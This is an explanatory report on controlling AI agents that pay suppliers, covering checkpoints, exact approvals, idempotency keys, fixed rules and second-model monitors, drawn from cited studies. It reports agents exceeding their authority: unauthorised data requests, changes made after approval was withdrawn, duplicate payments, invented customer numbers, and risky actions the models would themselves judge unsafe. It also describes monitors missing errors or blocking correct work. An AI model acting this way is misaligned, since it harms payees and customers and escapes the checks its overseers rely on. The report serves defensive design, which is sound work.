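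TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review considers the UK's Senior Managers Regime robust for the first three roles but sees a possible gap in accountability at the last two, where people only approve or observe. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that Mills would take the FCA's own use of AI as far as the consultant and approver stages, but not to observer.

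Unclear liability can also limit what AI agents do without approval. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a firm that doesn't know who would bear a loss caused by a customer's own AI agent will probably ask the customer to confirm every step.

The roles are most useful when a firm assigns them separately for each action. For example, staff might observe while an agent matches invoices, approve its large payments and change bank details themselves. The assigned role also has to match what people do in practice. Hsu and colleagues would class an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the firm can see from the log that approvers accept its proposals by reflex.

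### A supplier-payment agent, action by action

The table sorts the actions of an agent that pays garages and other suppliers for a UK insurer. It uses the £1,500 and £250 thresholds and treats the whole payment as the possible loss, which tends to send too many payments to review rather than too few. The other limits are examples, and a firm would need to set its own.

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | What decides the group | Group and limits |
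|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Nothing to undo | Changes nothing | **Run** |
| Match an invoice to an order and save a draft entry in the accounts | Yes, until the monthly accounts close | Internal and easy to correct | **Run** |
| Email a supplier to ask for a missing order number | No | Repetition: the same short message each time | **Run within limits:** approved wording, address on file, two emails per invoice |
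| Schedule a next-day payment of up to £1,500 to an established supplier | Yes, until the bank sends it | Size: below the break-even loss | **Run within limits:** matches an order and the supplier's usual range; pause after £50,000 to a recently changed account, or 1.5 times any other account's busiest day |
| Schedule a next-day payment above £1,500 to an established supplier | Yes, until the bank sends it | Size: above the break-even loss | **Ask a person** |
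| Schedule the first payment to a new supplier | Yes, until the bank sends it | Novelty: errors are more likely | **Ask a person** above £250; otherwise the same limits as for recently changed accounts |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | Yes, though the supplier may be paid late | People affected: one cancellation does little harm, but hundreds could | **Run within limits:** ten a day |
| Accept new payment terms or settle a disputed invoice | Only if the supplier agrees | Legal effect: binds the insurer | **Ask a person** with authority to sign |
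| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | Many later payments depend on it | **Never:** the agent may draft the change, but staff phone the supplier and enter it |
| Send an instant payment | No | No time to cancel, and next-day payments are usually enough | **Never** |
| Change its own limits, permissions or approvers | Yes, but not what the agent did in the meantime | Weakens every other check | **Never** |

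## Building the checkpoint and its fixed rules

A sorted list of actions protects the insurer only if the agent cannot get around it, and telling the agent to follow the list is not enough. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents that researches drug side effects. When the access rules were only in their instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests for the US drug regulator's data in 15 runs. When software outside the agents enforced the rules, no unauthorised request went through.

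### The path of a payment

For the insurer's supplier payments, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields: type of payment, supplier number, account number, amount in pence, invoice number and order number. It has no password or key for the payment system, so submitting this proposal is all it can do.
2. The checkpoint stores the proposal, gives it a unique transaction number and looks up the facts it needs in the insurer's own records.
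3. The checkpoint applies its rules, then allows the payment, refuses it or asks an approver.
4. A separate program, the executor, repeats the checks and sends the stored values to the payment system. Only the executor has the credentials to do this.
5. The checkpoint tells the agent the result.

If the agent sent the payment itself after step 3, it could send a different payment from the one the checkpoint had tested. Giving the agent credentials is also a risk, because an attacker can trick it into revealing or misusing them. *SoK* (2026), a review of security when AI agents buy and pay, recommends permissions for one narrow task instead of standing access to an account. It also warns that an agent can reason correctly and still produce a wrong transaction through an encoding or unit error. A field for the amount in whole pence makes such errors less likely than a sentence such as "pay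 the garage 1.200".

FORGE, a tool from Palumbo and colleagues, works similarly. It intercepts each action, gathers facts about it and evaluates the rules. A rule that forbids the action overrides any rule that permits it. For some requests, FORGE can add the credential itself once the rules allow the action. In their customer-service tests, the typical decision took less than a millisecond, so delay is not a good reason to skip the check.

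FORGE's guarantee depends on two conditions that any checkpoint has to meet. Every route to the outside system must pass through the checkpoint, and the facts the checkpoint uses must be correct, so they should not come from the agent. A firm can easily overlook a route. For example, if the payment system also collects batch files from a shared folder that the agent can write to, the agent can pay suppliers without going through the checkpoint. The executor should be the only program that can write to that folder.

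### Why an approval must be exact and short-lived

Suppose a manager approves a £6,000 payment to a garage at 10 a.m. and the executor sends it at 4 p.m. In between, the garage's bank details could change or the manager could withdraw her approval. Her screen might also have left out the account number, in which case she never approved that part of the payment.

AI products already have such faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. One product, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

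To prevent this, the approver's screen should show every field of the stored proposal. The approval should record the proposal's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character in the proposal changes. An approval for £6,000 to one account then cannot release £6,001 or a payment to another account. Each approval should also work only once and expire, perhaps at the end of the day, because the approver's reasons become less reliable over time.

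The executor then has to check the records again just before it pays. It should do this in the same locked step that commits the payment, so that no other program can change the account in between. For a next-day payment, waiting until shortly before the bank's deadline is safer than scheduling the payment in the morning and leaving it unchecked all day.

Agents cannot be relied on to make this second check themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or one of the conditions partway through. When the models were not told of the withdrawal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Their tools did not reveal every withdrawal, so they could not always have known. Timely notice cut these figures to one and zero,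 but a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, still went ahead in 10 of 36 runs. A check made in the same step as the change stopped every unauthorised change.

The checkpoint has to test an approval together with the facts behind it. Suppose one manager approves a payment to a garage's old account. The account changes, and a second manager approves the payment to the new one but then withdraws her approval. If the checkpoint tests separately whether any approval is still valid and whether anyone has approved the current account, both tests pass, even though the only valid approval is for the old account. Recording the version of the garage's supplier record in each approval lets the checkpoint test both conditions on the same approval.

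Locking is harder when approvals and payments are in different systems. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the payment system uses up the permit as it carries out the action. If the approval is withdrawn, the permit can still be used until it expires, so it should expire quickly, perhaps within a minute.

### How a retry can pay twice

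Sometimes the executor sends a payment and gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the executor sends it again, the garage could receive the money twice, but if it doesn't, the garage may receive nothing.

Single-use approvals do not fully prevent repeated actions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user confirms a $500 transfer and the agent receives a single-use permit. The transfer succeeds, but the message confirming it is lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new permit because the old one is used up, and a second $500 leaves the account. In the paper's 10,152 tests, which covered three model families and four kinds of unclear outcome, agents frequently repeated the request.

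The remedy is the unique transaction number, which programmers call an idempotency key. The executor sends it with the payment, and the payment system stores it. If the same number arrives again, the payment system returns the earlier result without paying again. The checkpoint has to assign the number because an agent might generate a new one each time it retries.

The executor must also record that it is about to pay before it contacts the payment system. If it crashes and restarts, it can then see from the record that the payment may already have gone out and that it must reuse the old number. Xu and colleagues' system moves each authorisation through three states, which for a payment amount to "approved", "sending" and "sent".

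This works only if the payment system honours the number. Otherwise, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the checkpoint can limit how many payments it authorises but cannot guarantee that only one takes place. The executor should then look for the payment in the bank's records before trying again, and leave the decision to a person if the records are unclear.

### What happens when a check breaks

The checkpoint should fail closed for payments, meaning it holds them when a check breaks, because the same fault may also have made the payment wrong. At Citigroup, the missing market data that hid the trader's mistake also weakened the warning about it. Holding a next-day payment for an hour usually does little harm by comparison. Staff need an alert when payments start to queue so that they find out before suppliers do.

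Programmers can make a check fail open by accident. If the database of past payments is down and the search for duplicates returns an empty list, the checkpoint may treat that as "no duplicates". The search has to return a different result when it fails than when it finds nothing. It also needs a time limit, because a search that never finishes returns neither result.

### Seven rules for a payment

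Most fixed rules for payments belong to one of seven types.

A format rule checks only the proposal. The amount must be a whole number of pence above zero, and the account number must have the right number of digits. The rule rejects "£1,200 approx." but accepts any wrong amount that is correctly formatted.

An authority rule sets which types of action an agent may propose. The insurer's agent may schedule next-day payments but not instant ones, so the checkpoint blocks any instant payment the agent proposes, whether for £5 or £50,000.

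The checkpoint refers any single payment to a person if it is above £1,500, above £250 for a first payment to a new supplier, or outside the supplier's usual range.

A running limit applies to the combined total of payments. If a payment would leave the total for a recently changed account above £50,000, the checkpoint refers it to a person, however small that payment is. The total must include payments the executor is still sending. Otherwise, two payments sent at the same moment could together exceed the limit without either being referred.

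A state rule requires the insurer's records to show that the invoice is open, the supplier is not suspended, and the insurer's account holds enough money.

An agreement rule compares the proposal with a source that the agent did not produce. The account must match the supplier's record, and the amount must match the order that a claims handler entered when authorising the repair. The agent must not have created the order from the same invoice, or the order and the proposal could contain the same misreading.

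A duplicate rule checks for another payment of the same invoice. It catches the duplicate created when an agent gets no reply and submits a new proposal. A check on the transaction number would miss this because the new proposal has a new number. The rule should ignore spaces and punctuation in invoice numbers, so that "INV-7316" and "INV 7316" count as the same invoice. This will occasionally match two different invoices, and a person can resolve those cases.

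### The whole set in pseudocode

The checkpoint runs `check` when the agent submits a proposal `p`. The executor runs `execute` afterwards, and again if it gets no reply.

```
check(p):
  any lookup below fails or times out          -> REFUSE
  Format:     a field is missing or malformed  -> REFUSE
  Authority:  p is not a next-day payment      -> REFUSE
  State:      invoice not open, supplier
              suspended, or too little money   -> REFUSE
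  Agreement:  account differs from the record,
              or amount differs from the order -> REFUSE
  Duplicate:  another payment of this invoice
              is waiting, SENDING or SENT      -> REFUSE
  Single:     above £1,500 (first payment £250)
              or outside the usual range       -> ASK
  Running:    would take the account's total
              past its limit                   -> ASK
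  otherwise                                    -> ALLOW

execute(p):
  lock the records
    if p is SENT: stop
    if p is not yet SENDING:
      result = check(p)
      if result is REFUSE: stop
      if result is ASK and no unexpired approval
        covers exactly p: stop
      mark p as SENDING and add it to the totals
  unlock the records
  pay(p, transaction number of p)
  when the payment system confirms: mark p as SENT
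```

Suppose an established garage sends an invoice for £1,000 of work plus £200 of VAT. The correct payment is £1,200. If the agent mistakes the VAT line for the total, it proposes paying £200.

| Rule | Payment of £1,200 | Payment of £200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | Passes | Passes |
| **Authority** | Passes: next-day payment | Passes |
| **State** | Passes: invoice open, supplier active, enough money | Passes |
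| **Agreement** | Passes: the account matches and the order says £1,200 | Fails: the order says £1,200 |
| **Duplicate** | Passes: no other payment of this invoice | Not reached, but would pass |
| **Single limit** | Passes: below £1,500 and within the usual £80 to £2,900 | Not reached, but would pass |
| **Running limit** | Passes: £5,300 in 24 hours, limit £13,500 | Not reached, but would pass |
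| **Result** | Allow | Refuse |

Only the agreement rule catches the £200 payment. Without it, the executor would underpay the garage by £1,000.

The checkpoint should tell the agent why it refused. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which an agent under attack completed about 45% of its tasks when the software silently blocked suspicious tool calls, and about 63% when the software also named the broken rule and asked for a new plan. Blocking was still necessary, because about 12% of attacks succeeded when the software only sent the message.

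Palumbo and colleagues also returned reasons for refusals. Their rules raised the share of airline customer-service tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. These results are much better than those in the study of blocked agents that Dantas and colleagues cite, but the two studies used different models and rules, so giving reasons may not account for the difference.

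A rejection message should name the field that failed but not the expected value. "The amount does not match the order" leads the agent to recheck the invoice. If the message included the order's amount, the agent could copy it, and the rule would then compare the order's amount with itself.

### How much simple checks catch

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) is the most direct study of such checks. It tested computer commands and code edits, not payments, but its definitions carry over well. The intended target is the correct effect of an action, which the experimenter fixes before anything runs. The verifier is a program that inspects the action beforehand and admits or refuses it. The realised effect is what the action then does.

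If the realised effect matches the target, the action succeeds. In a clean failure, the verifier refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent learns this and can try again. In a silent failure, as with the misread €4.82, the action takes effect but misses the target. In the garage example, the £200 payment is a silent failure if it is sent and a clean one if the verifier refuses it. A verifier could avoid every silent failure by refusing everything, so Althoubi also measures how many correct actions get through.

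The experiment tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid, and each of the rest had one of four planted errors: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also stopped 10.0% of the valid ones.

The checks for syntax errors and missing programs caught every such error and never blocked a valid command. All 198 false blocks came from the check on options, which also missed about 8% of invalid options. It compared each option with a list extracted from the program's help text, and those lists were incomplete.

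Althoubi reduced the false blocks to 7.0% by having the verifier let through one ambiguous type of option. The share of errors caught did not fall, but the test could not have shown a drop because none of the planted errors was of that type, though real errors might be. He suggests that the exact checks should block and the check on options should only warn. By the same logic, a payment checkpoint can safely refuse an account that doesn't match the supplier file if the file is complete, but it should refer the payment to a person if the file is known to have gaps.

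The code experiment used 640 edits to 224 files. It changed the files before applying the edits, for example by inserting a line above the target. The edits identified the place to change in different ways. Where the percentages in the table add up to less than 100%, the remaining edits failed cleanly.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
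| Quotes the old text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, closest match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotes the lines around it | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Gives line numbers, file shifted by one line | 0% | 99.1% |
| Names the function, file unchanged | 87.3% | 12.7% |

Edits that gave line numbers almost always overwrote the wrong lines, while those that quoted the text exactly never did. Edits that gave a function name failed when two functions had the same name. Closest matching had a silent failure rate that rose to 39% for edits with several parts, which makes it a worse compromise than it looks.

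Althoubi then built a tool that accepts a close match only if it is very similar and clearly better than the next best. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for closest matching.

A payment proposal can have the same weakness as a line number. If the proposal says "Pay the third supplier on the list" and someone re-sorts the list, the payment goes to the wrong company. If it gives the supplier's number, name and account instead, the checkpoint can refuse the payment when those details don't match.

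These rates would not apply to a bank, and might not apply even to other programmers. The planted errors were artificial, and Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid. He also assumed nobody was trying to deceive the verifier. The difference between quoting content and giving a position probably applies more widely than the exact figures.

### Turning written policies into rules

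Most firms already have payment rules, but they are written for staff. A rule such as "large payments to new suppliers need approval" cannot run as a program until someone defines "large" and "new". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that when a model translates written policies into executable rules, ambiguous wording may make those rules incomplete or incorrect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user.

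A condition usually needs a fact to look up and a value to compare it with. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) translates into a rule the policy that a car should close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. The rule reads the positions of the four windows, and if they are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, it closes the first two. A payment rule might read the number of days since an account changed, compare it with 30, and ask a person if it is lower.

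Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules itself. Its rules caught 87% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. But a rule against unsafe pouring banned a household robot from pouring anything, even water on a plant, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A payment policy could easily contain similar mistakes.

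More recent systems do better, but their error rate depends heavily on the task. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That task is probably harder than the one Habib, Zhang and Haider tested in November, which was translating single sentences about who may do what (*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, 2026).

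Their system translated 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system into rules. The model fills in a fixed template, and ordinary software builds the rules from it. The results were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for the other methods tested. A faithful result could still have minor problems, such as a name that is too general, and 77.0% had none. The researchers graded the results themselves, with a model's help but without seeing which system had produced each one.

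Of the 31 errors, 18 replaced a permission or duty with a statement that one thing belonged to another. Seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition. A dropped condition is especially dangerous for payments, because "may pay after the manager approves" becomes "may pay".

Testing a rule's form rarely reveals that it permits too much. When researchers planted 120 permissions that were too broad, such as access to a patient's whole record instead of an ID number, structural tests caught 9.2%. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model took 34 minutes to turn all 607 policies in the collection into rules that the software accepted. Acceptance only means that a rule can run, so two models also cross-checked the rules and people reviewed a sample of 100.

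Translating the rules back into English is more effective. Habib and colleagues' software writes each rule in plain English and asks a model whether the original policy states it. This check sent 10.5% of the policy sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. If the person corrected all 26, about 0.7% of sentences would still have a wrong rule. In a policy of 200 sentences, that is one or two, compared with about nine before the review.

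A correctly translated rule can still be impossible to enforce. The software that Habib and colleagues used to apply their rules could not test conditions such as "after registration closes", so 13.7% of the permissions would have applied at all times. They recommend leaving such permissions out, which denies the action until another program can check the condition.

VeriGuard, a system from Miculicich and colleagues, goes further. It flags ambiguities in a policy for clarification, writes code for the policy, tests the code and then proves mathematically that it meets a set of formal constraints. It made no errors in deciding who could see which intensive-care records. But a model also writes the constraints, so a person has to confirm that they match what the firm meant. In the experiments, a model also extracted the values for the rule from the agent's text at run time. The same action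 could therefore pass one day and fail another, so this is not strictly a fixed-rule check. Having the agent submit a structured proposal removes the need for this extraction.

The insurer's supplier payments need so few rules that it is probably best for a programmer to write them by hand with someone from the payments department. A model is more useful when a policy has hundreds of sentences. In either case, it is worth checking, as Palumbo and colleagues recommend, that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement behind it.

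### A valid payment can still be wrong

Fixed rules can confirm that a payment is well formed and authorised, but not that the insurer should make it. Althoubi describes the same limit in his verifier, which tests whether an action can be carried out as written but not whether it is the right action.

Suppose the garage invoices £1,200 for a repair it never did. The claims handler based the order on the garage's estimate, so the amounts match. The account is correct, the invoice is open and nobody has paid it before. The payment passes all seven rules, and the executor sends the money.

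The customer might have emailed yesterday to say that her car door is still broken. A person or a model that read the email could question the payment, but none of the rules uses it. The insurer could stop this payment with a rule that requires the customer to confirm the repair before the garage is paid, but only if someone had thought of the problem in advance.

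## Using a second AI model to check proposed actions

A second-model check could catch the payment for the car door that the garage never repaired. The checkpoint sends the proposed payment and the relevant documents, including the customer's email, to another AI model, which checks them for any reason not to pay. This check runs after the fixed rules. It can hold a payment that the rules allow but should never be able to release one that they block.

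### What the checking model sees and returns

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check on AI agents doing office work in a simulated hospital radiology department. Before an agent could save, forward or complete anything, a checking model received the proposed action, every document the agent could open, the documented events in the case and the written policy for the task, but not the correct answer.

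The checking model had to decide whether the documents supported the action. It looked for statements more certain than their source, findings recorded as present when the source ruled them out (or the reverse), wrong time references such as "new" for an old finding, and contradictions between documents that the agent had left unresolved. When the agent reported a task as complete, the model also looked for important omissions. It returned a code for each fault in a fixed format, so the checkpoint's software could act on the verdict without interpreting free text.

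After a refusal, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice. If the checking model itself failed, the checkpoint failed closed.

Experiments differ in what happens when the agent runs out of revisions. In the radiology study, the action stayed blocked, and the agent could send a question to a doctor. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the system let the agent's last proposal through after three refusals. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), stopped checking after two. This keeps an experiment moving, but in a bank the most doubtful payments would go out unchecked, so a person should decide them instead.

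More retries are unlikely to help. Only 28 of the 1,980 checked runs in the Sah study reached three refusals in a row. The checking model gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. Refusals the agent can't resolve should go straight to a person. For example, an agent can correct a misread amount but can't finish a repair, so a payment refused because the repair is unfinished should go to the claims handler.

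### The radiology experiment

Eminovic and colleagues compared three set-ups: agents limited only by their permissions and basic system checks, the same agents with 11 fixed rules added, and the agents with both the rules and the checking model. Depending on the task, the agents summarised a finding and recorded who had been told about it, prepared the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a patient's treatment), or updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

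The researchers wrote 48 fictional cases. For 43 of them they made a second version in which an outside document contained a realistic but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Six agent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked through all 91 versions, which gave 546 runs per set-up. The checking model was Gemma-4-31B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own server.

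Software compared what the agents had saved with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. An error was high-severity if it could immediately affect the patient's care. A task counted as completed only if the agent made no errors, asked for clarification where the case required it, and did not ask needlessly.

| | Permissions only | With 11 rules | With rules and checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
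| Runs with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| The same, ordinary records | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocks that stopped an error | – | 71 | 191 |
| False blocks | – | 125 | 404 |

The rules and the checking model together removed about a third of the high-severity errors. The checking model accounted for 3.5 percentage points of this reduction (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). The effect of the rules alone was less certain because its interval included zero. These are averages over the six agents, and the experiment was too small to show a clear effect for any one of them. It also did not test the checking model without the rules.

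In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as completed, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. A rule and the checking model both blocked the first attempt. The second passed the rules, but the checking model detected that the new status contradicted the report. The third attempt was correct.

However, two in three blocks were unnecessary. Agents usually revised the action and carried on, so the false blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed. They would be much more disruptive if a person had to review each one. There were 595 blocks in 546 runs, so a hospital that referred every block to its staff would have needed more than one review per run on average.

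Of the 170 runs in which the safeguards stopped at least one error, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. Sometimes the agent removed only the statement that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

Careless reading did not cause most of the remaining errors. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, equally often whether or not they later made a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in these cases cited it as their source. A rule can confirm that a transfer letter exists and belongs to the right patient. The checking model can compare the letter with other documents, but a convincing letter may mislead it too.

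The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions as the only safeguard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of cases and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. A firm with a poor agent would probably gain more from replacing it than from adding a checking model. All the cases were fictional and in German, so these rates are not forecasts for a real hospital.

### What checking does to longer tasks

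Sah and colleagues found, as mentioned in the first section, that a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions while agents rarely completed tasks safely. They simulated airline and shop customers who wanted to change bookings or orders. The agents were two small open models, and each model also checked its own actions in a separate run. A completed task counted as safe only if the agent had verified the customer's identity, obtained consent to the change and used no invented data.

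The table shows the results without a checker and with one that had the company's policy. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

| | No checker | Checker with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

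The 94% applies to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where nearly all the tasks it completed still broke a rule. Over 93% of this model's safety failures there involved invented customer or order numbers. The checker evidently missed most of these, whatever else it intercepted. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier lookup. A program can apply this rule exactly, so a firm has no reason to use a model for this check.

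Checking also delayed the work. After five turns of conversation, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without a checker and 9.3% with one. By turn 15, the two rates were almost equal, at 22.7% and 22.0%. The checked agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per task, partly because they also wrote a plan at each turn.

Giving the agents more turns did not make them safer. In a separate test in the shop, Sah and colleagues raised the turn limit from 10 to 80. Total success rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising, while safe success stayed near zero. This is weak evidence, because the success rates were far below the 21% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the gap to randomness in the simulated customers, but it seems large for that explanation.

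They conclude that agents are bad at recovering from a refusal, but their figures suggest that a refusal alone makes little difference. Runs with a refusal but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Success dropped to 7.7% in runs with both. These agents failed most tasks anyway, and the stronger agents in the radiology study coped much better with refusals.

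### Many small questions instead of one verdict

JevAct replaces the general question "is this action right?" with a list of narrow ones. A language model first turns the company's policy into yes/no questions for each type of action, 86 for the airline. The questions for a cancellation include whether the customer requested it and whether the customer confirmed the details. A logical formula combines the answers, because the airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds. Ordinary code calculates whatever it can from the records, such as dates and amounts.

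A decision model called Kev then answers the questions about the conversation by giving a probability for each permitted answer, rather than writing text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. This limits false blocks but lets doubtful cases through.

In telecom support, all eight agents improved, and the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts rose from 39% to 56%. In airline service, four agents improved and two got worse, and the average rose from 57% to 60%.

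The difference probably comes from the kinds of mistakes the agents made. Telecom agents often stopped before trying every repair step, and JevAct has a separate check that lists the remaining steps when an agent tries to hand the customer over to a person. That check was switched off for the airline, where it would have interrupted 26% of the handovers in tasks that the agents otherwise solved. The telecom improvement therefore came mainly from agents finishing their work, and an insurer should not expect the same improvement in stopping wrong payments.

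For the airline, the researchers also tested the parts of the gate separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Check before each change to a booking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. These figures come from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, so a difference of four percentage points is two tasks. In a repeat with another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full gate. For that agent, reconsidering a change helped whether or not the checking model had found a problem.

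The telecom gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. Also, of 101 wrong actions they examined, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the particular customer wanted. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a payment that follows the payments manual but settles the wrong claim.

Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 to check each airline task, and GPT-4.1 cost $0.0231 in the same role. Both amounts are negligible compared with the £6 for a clerk's review in the earlier example, so the number of false blocks that reach a person matters much more than the price of the model.

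### Why a model may refuse what it would do itself

Having a model check its own work can be useful, because models often recognise a risk when asked about it but take the same risk when they have a task to finish. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 328 risky situations. When asked whether an action was risky in a situation described in general terms, the models said yes more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of an agent taking the action, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they had to act in the same situation, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

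The last range overstates how often the models act dangerously, because Tang and colleagues selected situations in which an agent had already done something risky. Every record in the recognition test was risky too, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones show a similar gap between recognizing risks and avoiding them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked, agents with reasoning switched on answered that 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks should be stopped, yet they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms when acting. They also answered that 9% to 15% of the harmless tasks should be stopped.

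Part of the explanation is that judging is easier. The judge gets one question and a prepared file, whereas the agent has to find the facts and decide when it has enough. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five current models on customer service, legal, financial, medical and other tasks. The models judged a fixed action correctly in 78% to 98% of cases, but succeeded in only 31% to 61% when they had to investigate and then take a single action. In 37% to 67% of the cases where they acted, they did so before establishing everything the task required. Once they had established it, they nearly always acted correctly. When the researchers removed a decisive record, three of the agents still acted about half the time.

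That can't be the whole explanation, since many agents in *SEAM* had read the facts and went ahead anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looked inside models for the cause and found that information about whether an action was safe was still present while the model chose what to do. But when the researchers altered the model's internal state to change its judgement, its choice of action changed much less. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers teach models caution mostly in conversations and much less in tasks with tools, but did not test this.

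A model may take an action that it would judge unsafe if asked, so a separate check requires that judgement before the action can go ahead. In Tang and colleagues' tests, agents acted safely 14% of the time on average without help, 45% with safety instructions and 69% when a second run of the same model reviewed each action. The reviewing run first received a general description of the situation, because models judge such descriptions better than raw records. Most of the gain came from the first review.

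### Giving the checking model a written standard

Without a stated standard, a model that checks an agent's work relies on whatever it absorbed in training. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, gave the checking model published clinical guidelines. The agents it checked used hospital records to diagnose patients with one of three abdominal diseases, requesting examinations, blood tests and scans one after another.

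The method finds the guideline for the agent's diagnosis and asks the checking model whether each step fits it. The model's answer for step t is a rating r_t between 0 and 1. The ratings are then added up as log-odds, with later steps counting more:

S = Σ 0.5^(T−t) × ln(r_t / (1 − r_t))

where T is the number of steps. Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline well (0.9), the examination is doubtful (0.6) and the scan fits very well (0.95). Then S is 0.55 + 0.20 + 2.94, or about 3.7. If the scan had contradicted the diagnosis and scored 0.3, S would be about −0.1. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known outcomes, converts S into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

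The table shows how often the method scored a correct diagnosis higher than an incorrect one as the researchers added each part. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the checking model used | Correct ranked above incorrect |
|---|---|
| The case and the diagnosis | 65% |
| The record of each step as well | 69% |
| A clinical guideline as well | 79% |
| All the steps added up | 85% |

Converting the scores into probabilities barely changed the ranking but made the stated confidence much more accurate. With the whole method in place, the result rose from 63% with an empty guideline to 76% with a short abstract and 86% with the full text. For doubtful cases, the researchers added two checks. One consulted an extra guideline for the agent's diagnosis. The other compared the steps with guidelines for rival diagnoses, because vague advice can fit several diseases equally well. With three guidelines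 per case, the figure was 91% before these checks were added. Either check alone raised it to 93%, and both together raised it to 95%.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 cases with the tool's scores and rated its usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. Nobody measured whether they found more errors with it than without it. The test was also easier than hospital use would be, because every patient had one of the three diseases. An insurer could still use the idea by giving its checking model the section of the claims manual on when it may pay a garage, if that section is specific and up to date.

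### When both models make the same mistake

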